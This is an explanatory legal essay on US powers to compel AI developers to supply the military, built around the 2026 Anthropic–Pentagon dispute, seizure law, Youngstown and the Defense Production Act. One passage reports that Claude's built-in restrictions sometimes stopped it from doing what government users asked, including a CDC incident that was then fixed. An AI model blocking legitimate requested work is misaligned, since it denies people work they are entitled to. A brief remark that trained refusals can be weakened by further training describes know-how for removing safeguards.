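# Government powers to compel AI companies to serve military needs

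## The dispute of 2026 and the powers at issue

Armed forces now buy some of their software from companies that train general-purpose AI models, and these companies can attach conditions to what they sell. A red line is a use that a company will not permit, whatever the customer offers. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to drop two red lines in a dispute with the US Defense Department. The government responded with threats and penalties, including one it had never before applied to an American company. The dispute raised the question of what a state can do when an AI company refuses a military use.

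The government's mildest response to a supplier's conditions is to switch to a supplier with fewer, which takes no special power. In its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that everyone in the Anthropic litigation, including Anthropic, accepted that the department was free to find another vendor. By 1 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to use xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini and models from six other companies in classified systems. But in February an official had conceded to Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because in specialized government work "the other model companies are just behind."

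A government that cannot wait may order a company to supply it. The company keeps its property but cannot refuse the order. In the United States, the main instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A government can also take the property itself and compensate the owner, as governments have done with ships and factories. From an AI developer, it would presumably want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer.

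Finally, the state can exclude the company from public business. A department that excludes Anthropic stops buying from it and also forbids contractors to build Claude into the systems they sell the department. If the department merely bought elsewhere, contractors could still use Claude in those systems.

In 2026 the US government threatened to order Anthropic to supply it, then excluded the company as a supplier. The courts recorded no threat of seizure.

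### Three ways to limit a model

How much the government can achieve with any of these powers depends on the kind of limit it faces. The court records describe three kinds.

Anthropic trains some limits into Claude. For example, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution", a set of principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. These limits are stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes them.

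Real-time safeguards are separate from the model's training. They detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and they can sometimes intervene.

The usage policy is a list of things the customer agrees not to do. No technical barrier stops a customer from breaking that agreement.

Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had only some of these safeguards. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov was a trained model, so it had any safeguards that Anthropic had built in through training. The only remaining real-time safeguard was a monitor that recorded risk scores for prompts, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy applied in a looser form than the commercial one. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*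 allows such changes where the company judges the remaining protections adequate. By January 2026, the military's version permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The two red lines were contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically and could not directly see what the department did with the model. Giving up the red lines would have required Anthropic to sign a different contract, but not to change the model.

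The training matters for a different reason, which is that Claude itself may decline a task regardless of what anyone has signed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit stressed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One of these incidents, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, and the district court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

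### From the July 2025 agreement to the March 2026 designations

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Claude Gov followed in March 2025. On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and xAI announced its own the same day (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, 2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling. Anthropic's prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were already in force, and the department had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance despite them, after 18 months of vetting.

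The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

From early December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language. They also met on 4 December, and the meeting caused a lasting grievance. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions, but the district court treated it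 as an offer of flexibility.

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Ma (2026), Michael said the department was shocked to discover, after that raid, how much it relied on Anthropic. Michael also complained in court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Nobody disputed that Amodei then told the department the company had no objection to that use.

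On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War. (The department has used that name since an executive order of September 2025, though the Congressional Research Service, in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls it a secondary designation.) Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In a race, he wrote, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Anthropic, which had been negotiating its own terms, now needed an exception to a rule for all suppliers.

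Amodei kept arguing his case, privately in an email of 15 January and publicly in an essay that called for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. He met Hegseth on 24 February. In the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or compromised. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier could compromise government systems. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

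*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) calls these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential. A defender of the department could answer that dependence on a supplier makes it both essential and dangerous. That is a fair point about the department's worry, but the remedies still conflict, because one would force Claude into military systems and the other would force it out.

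On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In a statement released later that day, Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. O'Brien (2026) reported that the company was not walking away from the talks.

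At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted that Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. The Defense Department and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Trump warned the company to be helpful during that period or face "major civil and criminal consequences." A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He directed the department to designate the company and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. The same post said Anthropic would continue serving the department for up to six months. Neither Trump nor Hegseth named a law that allowed the government to exclude the company while telling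 it to keep supplying.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), released the same day, promised to fight any designation in court and argued that Hegseth had no authority over contractors' unrelated business. In an interview with CBS News, Amodei called the move "retaliatory and punitive."

On 3 March Hegseth signed two formal designations, one under Section 3252, a defense procurement law, and the other under Section 4713, a 2018 federal procurement law. Anthropic received both the next day. The district court struck down the Section 3252 designation in August 2026, and the appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation in September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed that case as ongoing in November.

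### The government's case and the company's case

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the country fights and what its military may not do. DefenseScoop reported Michael's position that the Pentagon will follow existing law on surveillance and security but will not let suppliers write its rules of operation. Nobody elected the people who drafted the vendors' terms, and a department with many vendors could end up fighting under a different set of private rules for each one.

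There is also a practical argument, probably the better one, that terms need interpreting and hard cases can arise when there is little time to decide. Michael told Pirate Wires that he went through scenario after scenario with Anthropic, then objected that no one could list every exception for "a three-million-person department" or predict the future. In one of his examples, reported by The Republic, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves 90 seconds to respond. A human operator might not be able to make out the target, while an autonomous interceptor would pose little risk because it fires at a missile in space. The interceptor selects and engages its target without a person, which is how Amodei defined a fully autonomous weapon, but it need not kill anyone. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether a ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers it, and there would be no time to consult them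 during an attack.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that a vendor able to withhold critical technology, or put conditions on it, can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

Amodei agreed that the department "makes military decisions" and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company claimed a supplier's ordinary freedom to refuse to sell a product for a job the product cannot safely do. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and judged it too unreliable to select and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and offered joint research to make them more reliable. The department did not take up the offer.

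The objection to mass surveillance is different because better models will not remove it. Amodei pointed out that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do this for everyone. "Any lawful use" would therefore permit surveillance that Amodei considers legal only because the law has not caught up.

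Anthropic responded to the allegation that it held a veto by saying that the department could leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. After the designations, he promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to provide models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. In the same statement, Anthropic disclaimed any say in particular operations and distinguished this from limits on broad areas of use, which the customer knows in advance.

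Each side has an awkward fact to explain. The department had worked under these two limits since March 2025 and said it had no interest in the uses they ruled out, so it is hard to see how they hindered it in February 2026. It has to argue that the principle, or some future need, justified the dispute. Anthropic offered to leave, but such an offer is worth less when the customer has no equally good alternative, and an official had admitted that the department had none.

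Both sides also relied on the word "lawful", but existing law settles less than the word suggests. Senator Elissa Slotkin told Axios that the dispute was "happening because Congress has not put clear limits" on AI in lethal weapons (*Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*, 2026). In the government's view, Congress should set those limits, not a company through its contracts. Anthropic's position was that, until Congress acts, it would rather lose the government as a customer than give up its contractual limits.

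## Requisition and plant seizure, from the First World War to the steel case of 1952

Anthropic was prepared to lose the government as a customer. Manufacturers in the two world wars could not count on having that choice, because Congress had let the president order goods from them and take over the plant of an owner who refused. Taking property this way, with compensation, is called requisition. Several of the wartime laws are still in force, but Congress wrote them for rifles, ships and steel, and it is far from clear that they cover an AI company's model weights.

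### Smith & Wesson and the law of 1916

Section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916 let the president, in wartime or when war was imminent, order a company to supply anything it usually made or was capable of making. The company had to put that order ahead of its other work. If the owner refused, the president could take immediate possession of the plant, and the owner risked up to three years in prison. Much of this scheme survives in 10 U.S.C. § 4882, one of the sections that the editors' notes in the U.S. Code trace to section 120.

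In 1918 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which supplied the Army with revolvers, lost a case before the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes. The company told the board it would not comply. Its letter, preserved in Utah Digital Newspapers' *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest*, objected to the board's "fantastic method" of dealing with employees. In September President Woodrow Wilson approved a takeover of the company's plant in Springfield, Massachusetts. The New Zealand Herald's *Disloyal Strikers* (1918) reported the decision alongside Wilson's denunciation of war workers who had struck despite labor's promise to accept the board's awards. The War Department ran the factory through a government corporation and returned it in early 1919, after the armistice.

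The legal basis for this takeover is open to question. Under the 1916 Act, an owner could lose a plant for refusing an order for goods, but Smith & Wesson had refused to accept a ruling about its workforce. Justice Felix Frankfurter reviewed the history of such seizures in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court case about President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He counted eleven industrial seizures by Wilson and wrote that Wilson "acted, or at least purported to act," under authority from Congress.

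### Strikes and a stubborn retailer, 1941 to 1945

In September 1940 Congress put a similar power into section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, the law that introduced peacetime conscription. The government could use section 9 even when the country was not at war. Justice Tom Clark later noted in the steel case that both section 9 and the 1916 law provided for seizure when a producer "refused" to supply essential defense goods, but not when the producer "failed" to. Section 9 was therefore poorly suited to strikes, since an owner whose workers have walked out has failed to deliver but has not refused.

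The first big test came in June 1941, six months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, when a strike stopped production of military aircraft at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California. President Franklin D. Roosevelt ordered a seizure on 9 June. His order cited the Constitution and laws in general terms, and Robert Jackson, then attorney general, defended it as resting on "the aggregate of the Presidential powers". Soldiers dispersed the pickets, work resumed under Army control, and the Army returned the plant in early July. The owners had binding contracts to supply the government and could not end the strike themselves, so they all but consented to the takeover.

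Sewell Avery, chief executive of the mail-order and department-store company Montgomery Ward, began resisting the new War Labor Board in 1942. That year, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, he refused to accept a deal with the union at the company's Chicago warehouse unless the president personally ordered it. Roosevelt gave the order, and Avery yielded under protest. A year later Avery refused to renew the contract, obey the board or recognize the union.

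On the evening of 26 April 1944, 30 soldiers with rifles entered Montgomery Ward's Chicago headquarters to enforce a federal takeover, according to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*. The Commerce Department took charge, and the next day soldiers carried the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government returned the Chicago properties after an election settled who represented the workers, but Avery kept defying the War Labor Board. In December Roosevelt seized the company's properties in other parts of the country as well, and the Army ran them until October 1945.

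By then the government had a better statute, the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which allowed it to seize a "plant, mine, or facility" equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of articles when a labor dispute threatened the war effort. Montgomery Ward argued that it was a retailer, not a producer. It won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (*United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, 1945) but lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (*United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, 1945). The appeals judges noted that the company had filed 35,466 applications for priority in obtaining goods, each claiming that it needed them for the war effort. The Supreme Court later set aside the appeal ruling as moot because the Army had already left. Even so, an appeals court had been willing in wartime to treat a catalogue retailer as a producer.

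Most of the plant seizures of both wars grew out of labor disputes. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, a maker of radio tubes with about 5,000 employees sued an Army colonel who had seized its plants after the company resisted a wage order. The Navy, however, took over Brewster Aeronautical in 1942 because the company was badly run and delivering aircraft late.

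None of these owners objected to how the military would use their products. Smith & Wesson was willing to arm soldiers, and Ken-Rad's complaint concerned wages. An arms maker also had no practical way to control how the Army used a revolver once the Army owned it. That probably explains why the seizure laws cover price, quantity and delivery in some detail but not an owner's conditions on use. A software company, by contrast, licenses its product and can attach conditions that last as long as the customer uses it. The wartime cases are good evidence that a government can override a defiant owner, but weaker evidence about an owner like Anthropic, which was willing to supply the product, though not for every purpose.

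### What the government owes the owner

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use, even temporarily, without "just compensation". Relying on two recent decisions, Justice William O. Douglas wrote in the steel case that the government must pay for the time it holds seized property, even if that is only a week or a month.

*United States v. General Motors* (1945) arose after the government took part of a Chicago warehouse that the carmaker held on a long lease. General Motors had to clear out its stock for the government, which might stay only a year. The Supreme Court held that the fair price was what a short-term tenant would pay for space in those circumstances, and that the cost of moving out was evidence of that price. The Court kept the general rule that the government pays for the property it takes, not for the owner's lost profits.

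*United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) concerned a mine that the government had seized in 1943 to prevent a national coal strike. The government argued that it had never taken the mine, because the company's own managers had kept running it. The Court held that the government had taken the mine and, as its operator, had to bear a loss of a little over $2,200 caused by following a War Labor Board ruling.

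Both rules would be awkward to apply to an AI model. Much of a closed model's value lies in nobody else having a copy, and each extra holder makes theft more likely. Copying the weights could therefore take more from the developer than it appears to, even though the developer would keep the original and could go on selling access to it. There is also little market price to go by, because developers of closed models seldom sell the weights. The July 2025 award to Anthropic, with its ceiling of $200 million, was for prototype work under agreed conditions, so a court would still have to work out what the government should pay for a copy with no conditions.

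The weights would very likely count as property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. AI companies have begun to use this argument. Lawfare describes a suit in which xAI claimed that a California disclosure law took its trade secrets without payment. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that its high-level disclosures threatened any secret, and xAI appealed. A company ordered to hand over its weights would not have that problem, because the order would cover the secret itself.

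The need to pay compensation is also an obstacle to taking the companies instead of their models. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI producers, arguing that AI came from the "collective knowledge of humanity". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that this would violate the Fifth Amendment even if Congress enacted it.

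### The steel seizure of 1952

During the Korean War, the Supreme Court considered whether a president could seize industry without a statute authorizing it. In December 1951 the United Steelworkers gave notice of a strike after talks on new contracts had failed. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postponed the strike while the board worked. In March the board recommended terms that the union accepted but the steel companies rejected. The union then called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952.

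A few hours before that deadline, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents as operating managers for the United States, and the order left existing management in place unless he directed otherwise. The companies could keep paying dividends. Sawyer could, however, set the terms of employment, which were the subject of the dispute.

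The military need was real. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, swore that a stoppage would quickly cut the production of weapons. He said that 35% of the output of one form of steel went into ammunition, and that 80% of that ammunition was going to Korea. The companies offered no evidence against this. Truman told Congress that the only other way to avoid a shutdown was to grant the companies a large price increase, which he believed would wreck the government's anti-inflation program. He also told Congress that it was free to overrule him, but it took no action.

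Truman had chosen not to use three statutes. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have sought a court order delaying the strike for up to 80 days. The government argued that the Wage Stabilization Board had already obtained a 99-day delay. Title II of the Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment and condemn land, but government lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president order goods for the armed forces and seize the plant of a producer that refused or failed to deliver them. Clark found that the government had made no effort to follow that act.

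The Taft-Hartley Act hurt Truman's case mainly because Congress had left seizure out of it. While debating the act in 1947, members considered letting the president seize struck plants in an emergency, but the House rejected the proposal by more than three to one. Truman had therefore used a method that Congress had declined to give him.

On 2 June 1952 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and the government admitted that no statute authorized the seizure. Black accepted that the commander in chief may direct armies in a theater of war, but wrote that taking private property to keep production going "is a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities." Justice William O. Douglas added that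 only Congress can authorize a taking because only Congress can raise the money to compensate the owners. The government returned the mills, and the workers struck for 53 days.

### Justice Jackson's three categories

Jackson was by then a justice, and the government quoted his 1941 defense of the North American seizure to him. He replied that a judge could not treat an advocate's press statements as authority, "even if the advocate was himself." His concurring opinion has been more influential than Black's because it offers a way of sorting cases by what Congress has done, on which, in his view, the extent of presidential power depends.

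The president's power is greatest when he acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress, because he then has all the power of the office plus everything Congress can delegate. Jackson wrote that a seizure under a statute would be supported by "the strongest of presumptions", and that a challenger would carry a heavy burden.

If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on the office's own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which Congress and the president may share authority or it may be unclear which of them has it. He expected the outcome of such cases to depend more on events than on legal theory.

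The president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He can then win only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this category. The government had conceded that no statute authorized it. Congress had also set its own methods for getting supplies and dealing with strikes, and Truman had used a different one.

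The decision left open whether a president could ever seize property without a statute. Clark believed that the Constitution gives a president extensive authority in a grave emergency for which Congress has prescribed no procedure. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. Frankfurter did not decide whether a president could act if there were no legislation on the subject, or if the seizure were brief and would end automatically unless Congress approved it. The three dissenters would have upheld Truman's order. They relied on a long history of presidents acting first and Congress approving afterward, including Abraham Lincoln's seizure of rail and telegraph lines in the Civil War.

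Frankfurter noted that of the twelve seizures Roosevelt made before the 1943 Act, three were authorized by statute and six followed the declaration of war. He thought the other three, all made between June and December 1941, were too few and isolated to establish a presidential power.

### The seizure laws still in force

A president who wanted to take over a supplier today would therefore look for a statute first. Congress let one of the laws Truman ignored, the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, lapse on 30 June 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The act still allows the government to put its orders first, but not to take the plant. Five other provisions are still law.

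| Provision | When it applies | What it allows | Owner's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. § 3816 (1948) | Peace or war | Possession of a supplier's plant, mine or other facility | Refuses or fails to fill an order |
| 10 U.S.C. § 4882 (formerly § 2538) | War, or when war is imminent | Possession of a plant able to make arms or necessary supplies | Refuses an order |
| 50 U.S.C. § 82 (1917) | War | Requisition of any factory or part of one | No refusal needed |
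| 47 U.S.C. § 606 | After a proclamation of war or a threat of war; for radio, also other emergencies | Use or control of radio stations and wire facilities | No refusal needed |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | Any time | Use of patented inventions and copyrighted works, subject to a claim for money | No refusal needed |

The seizure power most usable in peacetime is § 3816 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, the Selective Service Act provision that Truman chose not to use when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Under it, the president may order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. The supplier must give the order whatever priority the president sets. If it refuses or fails to deliver the right kind, quantity or quality, the president may take immediate possession of its facility and have a government agency operate it.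 The government pays a fair price for the goods or a fair rent for the plant. Willful refusal carries up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.

An order worth more than $25 million requires written notice to the armed services committees of both houses and a 60-day wait, during which either house can disapprove it. An order as large as the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 award would be eight times that threshold. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) makes the one-house veto hard to enforce, though the duty to notify and wait may well survive. The section's text still requires the president to consult the National Security Resources Board first, but a 1953 reorganization abolished both the board and its advisory role under the section.

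The wartime laws are broader. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section (§ 4882), still current in July 2026, lets the president order any "necessary products or materials" that an industry can produce. Section 82, which dates from March 1917, goes further by letting the president requisition a factory in time of war, even if the government has no contract with its owner and the owner has refused nothing. But Congress last declared war during the Second World War, and a company would surely dispute whether undeclared fighting is a "time of war".

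Only the president could decide to seize a plant. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders under the three plant-seizure laws, mostly to the secretary of commerce, but expressly kept the power to take property. Pete Hegseth could not have seized an Anthropic facility on his own authority under that delegation.

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the president's authority under Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 "sweeping and perhaps troubling". That description is fair for radio, where a proclamation of any national emergency is enough, but control of wire facilities requires a proclaimed state or threat of war. Editors' notes in the 2026 edition of the U.S. Code list no amendment to the section since 1951.

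### Could the government seize model weights?

Congress wrote none of these laws with software in mind. According to Lawfare, the Defense Production Act's powers of compulsion were "designed for steel mills and tank factories" and fit awkwardly onto a dispute about AI safeguards. The seizure laws fit even less well, because the government would first have to show that they cover a model's weights or the data center that stores them.

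Under § 3816, the weights would have to count as "articles or materials". A government lawyer could argue that a file on a drive is as much an article as a printed map. The law already treats weights as a thing in some settings, and Lawfare calls them "the actual technology item itself" in discussing export controls. But export control law expressly covers technology. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a trade case about digital models of teeth, a federal appeals court held that "articles" in the Tariff Act means material things and excludes digital data. That ruling does not bind a court reading a different statute, but a company's lawyers would naturally start with it.

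Section 3816 also does not mention services, whereas Neenan and Nicastro describe the Defense Production Act as covering contracts for materials and services. Access to a model over the internet looks much more like a service, because the customer receives answers while the weights stay with the developer. The government would have an easier argument in wartime, because § 4882 covers "products", an ordinary word for software.

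The government might instead seize the data center that holds a model's weights. The term "other facility" in § 3816 is broad enough to cover one, and § 82 defines a factory to include a building used for "any process". The Montgomery Ward appeal suggests that judges will read such terms broadly during a war. But § 3816 covers only a facility "of such person", meaning the supplier that refused. AI developers often rent servers from cloud companies, and a developer's refusal gives the president no right to servers owned by a cloud company that has not itself refused. Section 606 of the communications law is a poor substitute because it covers facilities for sending messages, and running a model is computing.

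If the government, or a contractor acting with its authorization, uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, Section 1498 lets the owner sue the United States for compensation but not stop the use. The section does not let officials enter a building or demand a file. It could matter a great deal if a contractor already held a copy of the weights for government use, because the developer's copyright claim would then be for money, even if the government had exceeded its license.

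Weights probably have no copyright, though, because American copyright protects human authorship and an automated training process sets the numbers in a model. The surrounding software has a stronger claim to copyright. If the weights are only a trade secret, the government cannot rely on the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* section, which lists patents, copyrights, plant varieties, chip layouts and certain designs but not trade secrets. The developer would rely on its contract and the Fifth Amendment. A free-speech defense looks less promising. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

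If no statute applies, a president might claim authority to seize model weights without one. Government lawyers would say that Congress has never considered model weights, which would put the seizure in Jackson's zone of twilight. The company would answer that Congress has attached many conditions to its seizure laws and has repealed the general requisition title, so a president who ignores those limits acts against Congress's will. The company has the better argument, at least in peacetime. Even the dissenters in the steel case stressed that it involved the whole of the nation's basic steel production and not "a single industrial plant". In 2026 the Defense Department had other AI suppliers, although an official thought they were behind.

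Congress could settle the matter by naming model weights in a new law. jhallard (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly points out in the blog essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the current rules matter less than they seem to, because a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite them. Black made much the same point about steel when he wrote that Congress's power to authorize a taking was "beyond question". But new legislation takes time and votes, and the government would still have to pay.

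If the government did get the weights, Anthropic's two red lines would lose their practical force as contract terms, and its real-time safeguards would not come with the copy. To run the model, officials would also need suitable chips, the software for it, and the access keys if Anthropic had encrypted the weights. Whatever Anthropic had trained into Claude would remain in the weights. Engineers can weaken trained refusals with further training, as outsiders have done with openly released models, but that takes skill and can damage the model in other ways.

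The earlier seizures avoided this difficulty because the people who knew the work stayed. Truman kept the steel companies' presidents as managers, and Pewee Coal's managers ran its mine for the government. The steelworkers' union had accepted the terms the companies rejected. None of the plant-seizure laws lets the president conscript a company's employees, so an AI researcher who objected to the takeover could resign. The government would keep the model as it stood on the day of the seizure, but would have to hire or persuade someone to maintain it and build the next one.

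## How the Defense Production Act compels a supplier

A government that took a company's model would still need people to run and improve it, so it would usually do better to leave the company in place and order it to supply the government. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows such orders. Neenan and Nicastro trace the Act to two wartime laws of 1941 and 1942, the second of which let President Roosevelt require companies to accept military contracts and put them ahead of private ones. Title I, which contains the Act's powers of compulsion, gives the president similar powers in peacetime, without having to declare an emergency.

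### What Title I allows

The powers come from one sentence in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. § 4511). Subsection (a) lets the president require companies to put contracts ahead of any others if the president "deems" them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which leaves much to the president's judgment.

The Defense Production Act lets the president give defense contracts priority over a company's other work. It also lets him require "any person he finds to be capable" of performing such a contract to accept it, so a developer that has never agreed to sell to the military could still have to take an order. The power doesn't cover employment contracts, so the government can use it to order a company to supply a model but not to order an engineer to work on it.

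The president may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities". An allocation is an instruction on how to divide a supply among its users, so it can affect a company's whole output rather than a single contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set the Commerce Department's standards for allocations. The department can make a company reserve capacity for future government orders, cap the quantity that goes to a particular use, or direct the company to take or stop a specific action. It is supposed to do so only when priority orders would not meet the need, or would meet it but cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy.

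Subsection (a) does not state who sets the terms of the contract a company must accept. The outcome of a dispute like Anthropic's would depend on this, because the company was willing to sell on its own terms.

Congress wrote one limit on purposes into the Act. Section 104 bars the government from using Title I to make a private person help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president, or a cabinet-level official designated by the president, authorizes it. This would not stop a determined president. The Act has no equivalent rule for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the subjects of Anthropic's two red lines.

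### Does every order need a finding of scarcity?

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes subsection (b) as a limit on all of Title I. On that reading, the president must always find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military cannot get it without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The government would have had trouble making those findings about AI models in early 2026, when several of Anthropic's competitors wanted the same military work.

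The statute requires these findings only when the president uses the powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An order that makes one company serve the Defense Department does not do that. The editors' notes in the U.S. Code support this reading, since they record that Congress in 1953 kept the powers for defense production and generally ended them for the civilian market.

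The neighboring subsection on energy, which Congress added in 1975, is further evidence for this reading because it requires findings before the president may "require priority performance of contracts or orders". Congress therefore knew how to put a condition on ordinary orders when it wanted one. President Trump's March 2020 executive order on COVID-19 is also consistent with this reading. In it, he made the findings for masks and ventilators and let the health secretary control their distribution in the civilian market.

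The narrow reading is clearly better, and under it subsection (b) would not have protected Anthropic from an ordinary order. It might not even protect the company's other customers, because it mentions only "material", and a government lawyer could argue that it does not apply to a service such as access to a model over the internet.

### Is access to a model covered?

The powers to require priority and compel acceptance apply to "contracts or orders", whatever they are for. The definitions of materials and services therefore matter most for allocation, though they also help show how far Congress meant Title I to go.

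Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, materials include articles, components, products and "items of supply", along with technical information ancillary to using them. A copy of a model that a company sells would probably be a product. The model weights alone are harder to classify because they are more like technical information, which counts only if it is ancillary to using something else.

Under the Act, services include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" a list of activities. Since 2009 that list has ended with "other national defense programs and activities", which is broad enough for most military uses of a model. A developer would have a weak argument that "effort" means human work and so excludes answers produced by a machine. People keep the servers running, and a telephone company provides a service even though its switches are automatic.

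The president could strengthen the government's position by designating AI as essential to the national defense, which would make it a "critical technology" under the statute. The statute's definition of "services" includes efforts to develop, deliver or use items based on a critical technology.

A developer would have a better argument from the definition of national defense. The Act defines materials and services by what each term "includes", but it defines national defense by what the term "means", so that list is closed. It covers programs for military "production or construction", along with homeland security, space, stockpiling, aid to foreign nations and "any directly related activity". Unlike building a missile, sorting intercepted messages is not plainly military production, so the government would have to call it homeland security or an activity directly related to something on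 the list. Courts would probably accept that, given how much subsection (a) leaves to the president, but the text does not guarantee it.

### How a rated order works

Presidents have delegated most of these powers. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 gives the Agriculture Department authority over food, the Energy Department authority over energy, and the Department of Health and Human Services authority over health resources, among others. The Commerce Department has authority over everything else, including AI models.

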